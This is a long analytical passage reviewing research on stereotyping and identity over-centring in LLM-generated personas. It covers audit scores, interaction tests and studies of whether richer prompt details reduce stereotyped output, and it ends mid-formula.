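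This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the human raters found more bias after the addition in 33 of the 40 cases. A judge that ignored the passages and always answered "more" would have agreed with them 33 times. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A second model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.2 in 32 of the 40 cases, exactly as often as a judge that always answered "more" would have. The two agreed on only five of the eight cases where GPT-5.2 found a decrease in bias, which is the result an auditor looks for when checking whether a remedy has worked.

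These figures concern bias, not over-centring, and are based on averages over many passages, so agreement about individual texts could be much worse. The judge may also share the writer's assumptions. A model that associates Black women with talking about their heritage may write such texts and also fail to flag them.

Human raters have a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues point out in *CoMPosT* that people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. A panel with no blind members might find a story about a blind man's heightened hearing convincing. The choice of raters therefore matters, and an auditor should report their agreement, corrected for chance, before relying on them.

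### A score for one text

Nobody has established a standard measure of over-centring in a single text, but an auditor could compare a marker's share of the output with its share of the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives eight facts about a woman, one of which is her race, and the model writes 12 sentences about her. A reader judges that five of those sentences would make little sense without her race. Race is then 12.5% of the prompt and 41.7% of the output, so its share of the output is about 3.3 times its share of the prompt.

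This score is only an illustration. One weakness is that it is calculated as if all eight facts deserved equal space, which is seldom true. If the prompt is about the day she decided to sue her employer for racial discrimination, five sentences out of 12 may be too few.

The score also depends heavily on the reader, since counting three sentences would give 2.0 and counting seven would give 4.7. A sentence about the woman's Black church choir could be counted as being about her race, her religion or her love of singing, so auditors need to set rules for such cases before they start reading.

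The most serious problem with the ratio arises when an auditor tests the proposed remedy. Suppose the original prompt had only four facts, and someone adds four hobbies and friendships. If the model still writes the same text, race takes up five of the 12 sentences as before, but its share of the prompt falls from 25% to 12.5%. The ratio therefore doubles from 1.7 to 3.3 for the same text. To compare short and long prompts, an auditor should use the share of sentences alone. The ratio is better suited to comparing texts written from the same prompt, for example to pick out the ones that most need a second look.

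### Several markers at once

Most personas have more than one identity marker, so an audit has to cover combinations too. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is a mistake to do this by checking whether a combination has a bigger effect than each marker alone.

In their example, a model rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. A Muslim woman gets both increases, so her distance from a Hindu man is √(3² + 4²), or five points. The usual check would report an intersectional bias because five is more than either three or four. But her scores include only the increases that women and Muslims get in general, with no additional effect from the combination.

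An auditor should compare the result for a combined group, such as Black women, with the sum of the separate effects of race and gender. Suppose identity takes up 5% of the sentences about White men, 15% for Black men and 10% for White women. Being Black adds ten points and being a woman adds five, so the expected figure for Black women is 20%. A result of 20% would be higher than for any other group, but the separate effects would explain it. If the result were 35%, the extra 15 points would come from the combination itself, which statisticians call an interaction.

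The marked-words method has a version of the same problem. Cheng and colleagues count a word as marked for Black women if it is significantly more frequent in texts about them than in either texts about White people or texts about men. The top word on GPT-4's list is "her". It passes both tests because of gender alone, since texts about women use it more often than texts about men or texts about White people of all genders.

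To look for real interactions, Rahul and colleagues created 10,000 fictional Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. They assigned these almost independently to keep any combination from being much rarer than necessary. Each person appeared in a short everyday scene, such as a queue at a public office. Language models then rated the person on 82 items from personality and mental health questionnaires.

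A regression first estimates the effect of each identity on the ratings, assuming that the effects add up. For every pair of identities, the researchers then measure how far the average rating lies from the regression's prediction. To find out how large a gap chance could produce, they create 2,000 datasets that keep each persona's predicted ratings but randomly reverse the direction of its deviations from them, and repeat the measurement on each. This preserves the separate effects and removes any interaction. A pair counts as significant only if its gap, adjusted for group size, exceeds the largest gap anywhere in 95% of these datasets.

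The test covered 738 pairs, each with at least 50 people. Across 13 open models, the new method found an interaction in an average of 3.0% of the pairs (22 of them), compared with 7.1% (52 pairs) for the usual check. Both methods found an interaction in only about nine of the same pairs per model, so the usual check also missed interactions that the new one found. On artificial data with no interactions, the usual check reported an average of 66.1 interactions per dataset and the new method 0.09.

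The strongest and most consistent interactions involved gender identity and sexual orientation. To confirm them, Rahul and colleagues used a double swap, changing "man" to "transgender person", "heterosexual" to "queer", and then both, in otherwise identical descriptions. In all 13 models, the effect of changing both terms differed from the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Similar swaps revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the models. The main analysis had too few people in each group to detect it.

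These effects were mostly small. A typical model gave queer transgender people anxiety scores 0.28 points lower than expected, on a scale from 0 to 21. In most models, this effect weakened or disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts. The study measured ratings, and it is still unknown whether the same combinations stand out in written portraits.

A model can over-centre identity even when race and gender don't interact. If identity takes up 20% of the sentences about Black women because race and gender each contribute their usual amount, 20% may still be too much. An auditor can find where the excess comes from by comparing the observed share with the sum of the two separate contributions. If the effects add up, fixing how the model treats race and how it treats gender should help, but an interaction needs to be addressed separately.

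The answer can also depend on whether the auditor expects the effects to add or multiply. In the example above, being Black triples the share of sentences about identity and being a woman doubles it. For Black women, multiplying the effects gives a prediction of 30%, while adding them gives 20%. Auditors should choose between an additive and a multiplicative scale before they look at the results.

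The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is broader, with 479,066 test items that add one or more markers to existing ones. When models continued passages about gender, adding "White" increased the bias rating that GPT-5.2 gave to all ten models, while adding "Black" increased it for six and reduced it for four. An auditor therefore cannot assume that adding more markers, or markers of more marginalised groups, always increases bias. But Rahul and colleagues note that paired designs like this one lack an additive baseline, so an auditor can use them to detect that a conclusion changes when a marker is added, but not to tell whether the markers interact.

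A marker's effect can also vary with the setting. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations. The prompt named only the occupation, and the models chose the workers' identities. The researchers then compared the workers' race and gender with official employment statistics. For each group, they plotted its share of the invented workers in each occupation against its real share and fitted a curve.

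The height of the curve shows a uniform shift, in which a group is overrepresented or underrepresented everywhere. Its slope shows exaggeration, in which a group is overrepresented in jobs where it is already common and underrepresented where it is rare. Both patterns appeared for Hispanic workers, who were overrepresented by 9.4 percentage points in the typical occupation and by more in occupations that have many Hispanic workers in reality. In Gemini 2.5's output, 99.9% of housekeepers were Hispanic.

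The models underrepresented Black workers by 10.8 points, and the slope for Black workers was flatter than in reality. They left Black people out of most occupations and kept them in a few, such as security guard and bus driver. An auditor needs to read the two numbers together, because the flat slope alone would suggest that the models stereotype Black workers less than the labour market does.

van der Linden and colleagues studied who appears in the output, not how much a text says about their identity, but the same distinction would be useful for over-centring. Suppose that real Black women bring up race in 5% of their sentences about hobbies and 30% of those about work. A model with figures of 15% and 40% adds ten points regardless of the subject. One with 2% and 60% has learned that race matters more at work and has overdone it. The average for both subjects together is 27.5% for the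 first model and 31% for the second, which would make them look much alike. Separating shift from exaggeration takes a human baseline for each subject, and few studies have even one.

### Small batches, many tests and harmless differences

Small batches can hide real differences. If the two batches in the "heritage" example had only 2,000 words each, with six uses in the target and two in the reference, the word would be just as frequent as before, but its score with the same prior would fall from 2.90 to 1.13. The auditor would then have no grounds for calling the word marked, even though the model might still treat the groups differently.

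In *CoMPosT*, Cheng and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 texts per batch to detect individuation and 41 to detect exaggeration, and they collected 100. But they based these figures on large effects, of more than half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would require nearly 400 texts per batch by the same kind of calculation. A remedy that reduces over-centring only slightly could easily look useless in a test with 50 texts per batch.

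Running many tests at once can produce false positives. If a batch contains 2,000 different words and none of them differs between the groups, up to about 50 could still score above 1.96 by chance. An auditor who then picks out the five that sound most like stereotypes will have a persuasive list that reflects only chance. Rahul and colleagues set a threshold that the largest of all 738 results would rarely pass by chance, and van der Linden and colleagues adjusted their significance levels for the number of tests. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), which used the log-odds method to study the plans of AI agents, has a simpler safeguard. It scores each word separately on two sets of tasks and ranks it by the lower score, so a word must stand out in both to rank highly.

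Repeating the whole audit on new texts is better still. When Rahul and colleagues did this for five of their models, they nearly always flagged the three main combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation again, but only about half of all the combinations they had flagged the first time.

Even a difference that remains after these checks may be harmless. "Freckles" is a marked word for White people in GPT-4's personas, which is fine. "Hijab" is a marked word for Middle-Eastern women, and although many of them do wear one, GPT-4 could still be mentioning it far too often. Rahul and colleagues say that the combinations they flag are candidates for closer scrutiny, and that whether any of them harms people is a separate judgement that depends on the setting.

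A human baseline helps with that judgement, but comparing counts of stereotyped words can mislead. Cheng and colleagues compared generated personas with self-descriptions by Black and White Americans, counting how often each used words from published lists of racial stereotypes. The models used more of these words than the people did. But GPT-3.5's White personas used more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, because the list included "tall" and "athletic", and the model often described White men that way too. Such a list could also catch little in a GPT-4 passage about a Black woman's melanin, her inner strength and the generations of strong women before her.

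## What did the study behind the proposal find as its prompts grew richer?

Unlike most studies of generated personas, *A Tale of Two Identities* has a human baseline. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited 141 people in the United States through Prolific and asked them to write about themselves, their average day, aspirations, defining traits, values and skills. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, then ran the answers through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, and dropped 15 people. That left 756 answers from 126 people, of whom 28 were Black, 26 Asian, 23 White, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native, 21 Hispanic, and six multiracial or of another background.

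OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same six questions in the role of each participant. Each model did this with four prompts. The first gave only the participant's race, the second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 participants, three models and four prompts, this produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

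One participant was an engineering project manager in her early fifties. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote about gospel music and tough love. Given her job as well, it wrote about decades in engineering, often as "the only woman and person of color in the room", and about the resilience this had taught her. It used the job mostly as a new setting for her race and gender. She described herself as a single parent of five who volunteered as a patient advocate and spent too much time in doctors' offices. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o's text seems to answer the question about defining traits, while hers is a general self-description. Still, no prompt mentioned her children, her volunteering or her health.

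### Which words marked each group

The table gives some of the marked words for each group, with all models and prompts combined. It leaves out most words that name the group, such as "asian".

| Group | In the models' texts | In people's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, friends, career, tech, analytical |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, traditions, elders, wisdom | business, helping, festival, native, morals |
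| Asian | parents, heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, student, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz, heritage | technical, science, god, design, freedom |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty, town, husband | husband, home, southern, children, son |

People's own words include some apparent stereotypes, such as "math" and "anime", but seldom refer to race or ancestry. The models' words for every group except White people refer to them constantly.

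Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also list the marked words for each prompt separately, which is the study's most direct evidence on richer prompts. With only race in the prompt, the top ten words for Asian personas included "heritage", "blend", "balancing" and "worlds". With the full profile, those four dropped out, and "hr", "students" and "physicians" came in. The list for the third prompt included "software" and "engineer", although that prompt did not mention a job, so the models had made one up. Both words left the top ten once the prompt gave the person's real occupation. This fits the idea from psychology that a detail helps most when it provides information that people would otherwise infer from a stereotype.

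Other groups benefited less. For Hispanic personas, "salsa", "arroz" and "tamales" disappeared from the top ten, but "abuela" (grandmother) stayed and "roots" entered. The full-profile list for American Indian personas still had "ancestor", "land" and "traditions", and no words about work. For Black personas, "resilience" and "music" stayed, and "hustle" and "grinding" appeared.

These lists rank words, so a word can leave the top ten without becoming rarer. A single participant can also affect the lists. "Bakery" is a marked word for White personas with full profiles, possibly because of just one baker among the 23 White participants, since the three models would have written 18 full-profile answers in that person's role.

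Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that race remained the main theme even with the full profile. The word lists alone cannot establish this, because the people in each group share a race but have different jobs. A comparison between races will therefore tend to bring out racial words even if each text is mostly about the person's work. The human-written texts make the conclusion more convincing, because the researchers sorted them by race in the same way and found hardly any racial words, even though the survey had asked participants for their race just before they started writing.

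However, the models had an instruction that the participants did not. The models' prompt called for five or six sentences or more and added, "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." If the persona specifies only a race, this comes close to an instruction to emphasise race. The instruction may therefore explain some of the difference between models and people, but the study cannot show how much. Comparisons between the four prompts are more reliable, provided that all four included the instruction.

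### The sentiment gap

The models' texts were also more positive than the participants'. The researchers scored every text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) with VADER, a program that applies rules about the emotional tone of words, and RoBERTa, a neural network. RoBERTa's average score for Hispanic personas was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. For Black people the figures were 0.81 and 0.55, for American Indian people 0.72 and 0.53, for White people 0.77 and 0.59, and for Asian people 0.74 and 0.66.

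Narayanan Venkit and colleagues see this as evidence of benevolent bias, particularly towards minority groups. But the gap for White people (0.18) was about the same as for American Indian people (0.19) and more than twice as large as for Asian people (0.08), so much of the extra cheerfulness seems to be how these models write about anyone. The gap for Hispanic people was 0.15 larger than for White people, but 0.11 of that difference came from the less positive answers of 21 Hispanic participants and only 0.04 from the models' more positive texts.

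Positivity can itself be a fault, as readers in *The Impostor is Among Us* found the positivity of AI-written personas unrealistic and generic. Sentiment scores do not show whether the praise is about someone's race, and the study does not report them separately for each prompt.

### How much of the gap did the fullest prompt close?

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues adapted four more scores from research on creative writing. Three of them use the distance between two embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 for texts with the same meaning, around 1 for unrelated texts, and at most 2.

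- Surprisal = 2 × the average distance between each sentence and the next
- Diversity = the average distance between all pairs of answers in a group
- Novelty = 2 × the absolute difference between the average distance within a group and the average distance in the whole collection
- Complexity = half of (word rarity ÷ the highest word rarity in the collection) + half of (spread of word meanings ÷ the largest such spread)

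High surprisal means that a text jumps between subjects. The next table gives the averages for each prompt, and its last column gives the share of the original gap between models and people that the fullest prompt closed. For diversity, that share is (1.713 − 1.621) / (1.910 − 1.621), or 32%.

| Score | Race | Race, age | Race, age, gender | Full profile | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
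| Surprisal | 1.165 | 1.237 | 1.242 | 1.267 | 1.276 | 92% |
| Diversity | 1.621 | 1.648 | 1.691 | 1.713 | 1.910 | 32% |
| Novelty | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.337 | 0.314 | 0.105 | 40% |
| Complexity | 1.720 | 1.692 | 1.690 | 1.717 | 0.656 | 0.3% |

Richer prompts appeared to nearly solve one of the four problems, partly solve two and have no effect on the fourth. Adding gender raised diversity by 0.043, while adding occupation, nationality and relationship status together raised it by only 0.022, even though those three facts reveal more about a person's life. But the researchers always added the facts in the same order, so the later ones may have had less effect because they came later.

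The 32% gain in diversity also doesn't show that the answers focused less on race. When the prompt gave only race, a model received the same description for all 28 Black participants, so the researchers were comparing 28 answers to one prompt with the writing of 28 different people. The full profiles differed from person to person, so the answers would become more varied even if the model did no more than mention each person's job.

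The gap between models and human participants also varied by race, which the overall scores don't show. With race-only prompts, the models' diversity was 1.684 for White personas, compared with 1.917 for White participants. For Asian personas it was 1.110, compared with 1.857 for Asian participants. The study breaks down scores by race for this first prompt only, so readers can't tell whether the richer prompts helped the groups with the largest gaps.

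### Problems with the scores

The reported diversity scores are higher than the formula allows. The squared length of the sum of n embeddings, each of length 1, equals n plus twice the sum of the cosines for all pairs. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(n − 1), and the average cosine distance is at most 1 + 1/(n − 1). The 21 Hispanic participants wrote 126 answers, for which the maximum is 1.008, but the study reports 1.974.

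Perhaps the researchers doubled diversity as well, since the formulas for surprisal and novelty both include a factor of two. If so, the 32% would still hold, because doubling every score doesn't change the proportions. The scores could then be compared with each other but not read as average distances.

The complexity scores also have a problem, because the formula cannot give more than 1 but the models' overall scores are about 1.7. In the results by race, the models score about 0.86 and people about 0.42, a ratio of roughly 2, compared with 2.6 in the overall results. Text length may also affect the scores, because one part is an average of word rarity that can depend on length.

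The length of the human answers is unclear. According to the paper, participants had to write at least 500 words for each of the six questions, and the survey lasted at most 30 minutes. That would require writing 100 words a minute without pausing. On the survey form, the 500-word minimum appears once, above all six questions, so it may have applied to all six answers combined. This would fit the project manager's answer, which is about 65 words long as printed.

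The 92% figure for surprisal depends on a doubtful human baseline of 1.276. Surprisal is averaged over individual texts, so the overall human score should fall within the range of the group scores. But 1.276 is higher than every score in the results by race, which range from 1.202 to 1.267. Those results omit the six multiracial and other participants, who would have needed to average about 2.1 to account for the difference. The five reported groups average 1.234 when weighted by number of participants, and the fullest prompt scored above that.

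Novelty compares how spread out a group's texts are with how spread out the whole collection is. The researchers interpret a high score as a sign that the models' themes differ greatly between races, but the formula does not directly measure that. If all the texts about one group were about fishing and all those about another were about chess, it would not register the difference in subject. It would also give the same score to an unusually varied group as to an unusually uniform one.

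There is an indirect connection, because if the texts within every group are more alike than texts in the collection as a whole, texts from different groups must be less alike. But this means novelty largely repeats what diversity already measures. In the race-only results, the five groups' novelty scores are in exactly the reverse order of their diversity scores, with American Indian personas the least diverse and most novel and White personas at the other end. The 32% and the 40% should therefore not count as two separate pieces of evidence that richer prompts help.

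### A second study with the same scores

The researchers ran the three models in spring 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (January 2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues reused the four formulas with seven models, including the newer GPT-5.1. They gave 124 people a two-hour questionnaire that included six creative tasks, such as inventing a holiday, and had the models do the same tasks in the role of each person.

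The models were again less diverse than people, scoring 0.169 compared with 0.191. They also scored higher on novelty and complexity, though the difference in complexity was much smaller than before (0.79 compared with 0.69). The difference in surprisal reversed, with the models now scoring higher than people (1.14 compared with 0.96), so they jumped around more.

The researchers also changed how they interpreted surprisal, treating a high score as a sign of less formulaic writing in the first study and of incoherence in the second. The two results need not conflict, because inventing a holiday is a different task from describing oneself. But if nobody knows whether surprisal should be high or low, moving it towards the human average is weak evidence of a better portrait.

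The follow-up also compared kinds of persona by how far their results were from people's, combining the four scores into one distance. Prompts with only demographic facts came closest, at 0.547. Adding people's own accounts of their lives and work increased the distance to 0.587, and using all the available information increased it to 0.601. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues suggest that a detailed persona may leave a model too little freedom in creative writing. The differences are small, and none of the four scores measures stereotyping. The same study measured demographic exaggeration directly in multiple-choice questions, where adding people's accounts reduced it in most models.

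### Algorithmic othering and the missing condition

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the overall pattern algorithmic othering. Othering means treating someone as "not one of us", and in the algorithmic version a model makes a minority identity highly visible while making the person less authentic. The researchers link this to harms including exoticism, which turns a culture into a spectacle, and erasure, which removes the differences between its members. The term has since spread beyond race, and the review *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025) applies it to how AI systems represent combinations of gender and profession.

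The evidence for high visibility is good, since the racial words appear in the models' texts and are mostly absent from people's own. The claim about authenticity is less secure because it depends on the four scores and the researchers' reading. They did not ask members of the groups whether the personas seemed authentic.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also write that the models fixated on race whichever prompt they used. But the details in those prompts were narrow. Age, gender and nationality are themselves demographic categories, relationship status was a choice between five options, and only occupation described how a person spends the day. The study therefore shows the limits of adding more demographic and status facts. It did not test hobbies, friendships or goals, so its results neither support nor contradict the proposed remedy.

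When the prompt gave the project manager's race, age and gender, GPT-4o gave her a passion for quilting, which let her "weave stories and histories" into something beautiful. When the prompt gave only her race and age, it had her cook to jazz, using skills "passed down through generations". Both hobbies led back to her heritage, so the presence of a hobby doesn't show that the model has stopped focusing on race. Specifying the hobby in the prompt gives the model less choice over what it is, but the model can still determine what the hobby means to her.

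The researchers could have tested the remedy directly with the data they had. Their participants had written about their aspirations, skills and daily lives, so a fifth prompt could have included a participant's answer to one question, and the model's answers to the other five could have been compared with the participant's own. If race took up less of the model's five answers than it did with the full profile, that would be evidence for the remedy.

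## Do hobbies, relationships and goals in the prompt reduce stereotyped output?

Several experiments have varied the amount of personal detail in prompts, and some of the longer prompts mention hobbies, family or ambitions. Most of the experiments measure how well models predict people's survey answers, how varied the models' opinions are, or how closely simulated personality scores match human ones. None tests whether adding hobbies, family or ambitions to a demographic prompt changes how much of the resulting text is about identity. The evidence on whether these details reduce stereotyped output is therefore indirect, and at first sight contradictory.

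Much of the contradiction comes from treating supplied and invented details as the same thing. A supplied detail comes from outside the model, such as from an interview or a profile that a researcher fixed in advance. An invented detail is one the model generates itself, usually based on the person's age, race and gender. The same sentence, "She repairs old radios", may be what a real woman told an interviewer or what a model generated for a 34-year-old Black woman. Only the supplied version adds information that the model could not have derived from the demographic facts.

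### Details from real people

The best-known experiment with personal details in the prompt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt and had a language model answer surveys as that person. To account for people changing their answers, they had the participants repeat the surveys two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency.

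On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the simulations based on interviews scored 85% by this measure, against 71% for prompts with only demographic facts. (Park and colleagues have since revised the study, and *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) gives the figure as 83%.) The interviews also narrowed the differences in accuracy between racial groups and between people of different political views. This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that real information about individuals helps most where the group label is least reliable.

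But the proposal involves far less information than a two-hour interview provides. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on short paragraphs that participants had written about themselves scored 70%, no better than those based on demographic facts. A long interview can contain the answers to some survey questions almost directly, which a few lines about hobbies usually can't. All of these scores are also for survey answers, so they don't measure how often a model mentions someone's heritage in prose.

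The follow-up study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. People's own accounts of their lives reduced demographic exaggeration in most models, but the researchers measured it only with multiple-choice answers.

### Fixed profiles of different lengths

Without interviews, a researcher can describe the same people at several lengths and compare the results. Yao did this for 20 people in *More Is Not More* (2026). Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users' conversations, both without a persona and with four increasingly detailed descriptions of each person. Another model split the answers into separate opinions, and Yao measured the average difference in meaning between all pairs of opinions.

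| Level | What the prompt adds | Effect on the variety of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An occupation, in one sentence | Large gain in all seven models |
| Basic | Name, age, race, gender and location | No consistent gain, and a loss in three models |
| Mid | Education, income, marital status, religion and politics | Almost none |
| Pro | A life story of about 150 words, with values, routines and worries | A gain in all seven models |

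In the three models that lost variety at the Basic level, prompts with only an occupation gave more varied answers than the Basic prompts on roughly 80 to 86 of the 100 questions. Yao suggests that demographic facts may narrow the answers towards a stereotype. But the Basic prompts added five facts at once, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. Human readers who compared 42 pairs of responses also judged the occupation-only version broader more often, by 38% to 29%, though the difference could be due to chance.

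The step from Mid to Pro resembles the proposal most closely, since it adds details of a person's life to a list of demographic facts. It made the answers more varied in every model, and in most models it did so on at least two thirds of the questions. This supports the proposal only weakly. Before measuring anything, Yao's procedure discarded statements in which a persona described itself, because these are not opinions. An answer that opened with three sentences about being a Latina could therefore get the same score as one that never mentioned it. As Yao notes, implausible or off-topic opinions could also score highly.

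Yao found that adding more personas was a more effective way to get variety. Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups and found that 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Adding personas helps someone who wants a wide range of views, but not a trainee counsellor who will meet only one simulated client.

For that client, a longer profile might reduce over-centring by diluting each fact in it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They gave small open models a question with two possible answers, changed one fact about the persona, such as whether it had a high or low tolerance for risk, and recorded the change in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities). In models not trained as chat assistants,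 the same kind of change had only 2% to 10% as much effect inside a long profile as it had alone.

Suppose a fact on its own raises a model's probability of giving one answer from 50% to 73%, a change of 1 in log odds. If 5% of that effect remains when the fact is part of a long profile, the log odds change by 0.05 and the probability rises from 50% to just over 51%. A profile that diluted the effect of race this much could greatly reduce over-centring.

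The result is weaker support than it looks. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether the effect shrank because of the other facts in the profile or because of the prompt's length and the statement's position. Irrelevant text of the same length might have worked just as well. The remaining effects were also so small that the numerical precision of the calculations mattered. Finally, the study tested a choice between two answers, which is very different from a page of prose, where a model has room to mention everything in the prompt.

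Diluting the effect of identity would remove many errors, but it would also remove some real differences between groups. In a separate comparison with American surveys, the models got the direction of a real difference right only 57% to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

The psychology experiments suggested that a detail helps most when it is relevant to the judgement. Zhou and colleagues tested something similar by pairing a country (the United States or India) with a personal preference that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. After later training, the country mattered relatively less beside a relevant preference in three models and more in one, with no clear change in two. So a rule that holds for people and some models may not hold for another model.

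### A profile that never changes

A fixed profile is also limited because it doesn't change with the situation, as people do. Someone may talk about race with her sister but never mention it in a forum about radios. If every prompt starts with her race, the model has to infer from the situation whether it matters.

Harry and Feng compared variation in people and personas, using three posts that each of 1,667 Reddit users made in different forums. Each post had scores for five broad personality traits, such as extraversion. Only about 1% of the variation in these scores came from stable differences between people, and nearly all the rest came from the same people behaving differently in different forums. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played these people from fixed profiles, stable differences accounted for 91% of the variation. Mentioning the forum in the prompt reduced this to 80%.

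An earlier analysis of the same posts put the variation within each person at 72% to 74%, so the exact human figure depends on the method. By either measure, the simulated people were much too consistent. The experiment measured personality and did not compare short profiles with rich ones, so Harry and Feng's claim that richer profiles can't solve the problem rests on a mathematical proof.

The proof starts from the fact that a model's output can depend only on the profile, the situation and chance. The researchers assume that neither the profile nor the choice of situation gives any information about how the person differs from what is typical of their type in that situation. The output therefore can't be correlated with those differences, no matter how long the profile is or how large the model is.

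Harry and Feng acknowledge that the assumption can fail if someone builds the profile from the person's own behaviour in different situations. Such a profile could include details about when identity matters, which the proposal does not mention. For example, "She talks about race with her sister but seldom at work" gives a model this information directly, while a list of hobbies doesn't. None of these studies tested whether models would follow such an instruction in prose.

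In their other experiment, Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a study of how 829 Black adults responded to advertisements for clinical trials. The study had measured six interactions between one advertisement's theme and people's trust in the healthcare system. A fixed persona matched the direction of five of the six, but matched none after the researchers added one neutral sentence about the theme. A comparison between one short prompt and one long prompt may therefore reflect their wording more than their length.

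### Details that the model invents

Writing hundreds of life stories by hand is slow, so companies often have a model write them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes free-form profiles written by models as the most common way to produce personas at scale in industry, and tests what happens as models invent more of each persona's details.

The researchers started with 1,000 people per American state, based on census data about age, sex, race and location. Six open models added details to make three versions of the personas. The first had facts such as income and occupation, the second also had subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, and the third was a free description of the person. Models then voted as these personas in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024.

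Simulations that used only the census facts came closest to the real results. As the models invented more details, the simulated voters moved further to the left, and in one set of simulations with Llama 3.1 70B the Democrats won every state in 2024. Most of the models showed the same pattern, although another, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right. The invented details also changed opinions on less political subjects. Personas with more invented details were more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*, though there was no human baseline for that question.

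Li and colleagues' experiment shows that these models invented an unrepresentative population, but not that hobbies or added detail do harm. The models invented people's politics as well as their leisure preferences, and giving too many personas liberal views would be enough to swing an election regardless of their hobbies. Li and colleagues also did not compare the invented profiles with equally long ones based on real people.

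Their analysis of the profiles themselves is more relevant to over-centring. Descriptions became more positive as the models added more to them. In the free descriptions of people in Florida, "love", "proud", "family", "community", "cultural" and "heritage" were prominent, while words about hardship were absent. "Heritage" was also one of the marked words for minority personas in earlier studies, but this count covers everyone in the state together, so it doesn't show whether the word was more common for some groups.

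*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bare demographics with invented biographies more directly. Twelve models took part in simulated versions of 15 earlier studies with human participants. One prompt gave only sex, age, education and income. Another added a biography with a name, personality, hobbies, social life and experiences. One biography described Marcus, a warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's football team. The biographies left out anything about privacy.

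The researchers scored each simulation from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the human results. On questions about attitudes, the biographies scored 70.9, compared with about 66 for demographics alone. In tests of behaviour, such as whether people would give their real name to a website, the biographies scored lower than the demographic prompts, which averaged 56.7. Over all 30 tests, the averages for every kind of persona were between 58.7 and 59.5, so adding details such as Marcus's football coaching seems to have made the simulations neither better nor worse overall. The demographic facts did not include race, and the scores measure agreement with published results, so the study can't show whether the biographies were less stereotyped.

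In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic claim, that a more detailed and realistic profile is all a model needs to simulate human personality. They had one model, DeepSeek V3, fill in a personality questionnaire as 600 different people, then measured how far the average scores at each age were from those of real people.

| Profiles | What changed | Distance from human scores |
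|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model expanded basic demographic facts into profiles | 70.25 |
| Honest answers | Same profiles, with an instruction not to appear idealised | 63.45 |
| Novel | The model wrote each person as a character in a story of at least 2,000 words | 51.21 |
| Literary characters | Characters by human authors, from the online database Wikidata | 23.75 |

The distance fell by 46.5 in total, but the changes to the prompts differed in more than the amount of detail. The instruction to answer honestly added no facts about anyone. Almost 60% of the total improvement came when the researchers replaced the whole population with literary characters. Wikidata holds short structured facts, so the characters' profiles may well have been less detailed than the 2,000-word stories. The model may also have known many of the characters from its training text.

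The comparison between ordinary profiles and stories is the most relevant here, because the story prompt specified characters with memories, goals, fears and relationships. The distance to the human scores fell from 70.25 with ordinary profiles to 51.21 with stories. The largest improvement was in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, where the ordinary profiles had been far too cheerful. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness also came closer to the human scores, but extraversion moved further away. The story prompt also changed the length and style of the writing, so the improvement can't be attributed to goals and relationships alone.

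Bai and colleagues also took five profiles, removed much of the content and had the model fill in the questionnaire 300 times with each version. Even with the shortened profiles, most pairs of people were easy to tell apart by their answers. One pair was almost impossible to distinguish, but restoring the missing details raised their separation from 0.08 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Detail was therefore most useful for people whose profiles were otherwise similar. But the model had invented those details, so they distinguished the two people without making either more like a real person.

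### Why the results conflict

Some of the results only seem to conflict because the experiments measured different things. The same biographies could make simulated opinions more varied, make simulated election results less accurate and leave the average score for privacy unchanged, all at the same time.

The difference between supplied and invented details explains more. When a model invents a life from a demographic label and then writes about it, the probability of a particular theme is

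P(theme | identity) = Σ P(detail | identity) × P(theme | identity, detail)

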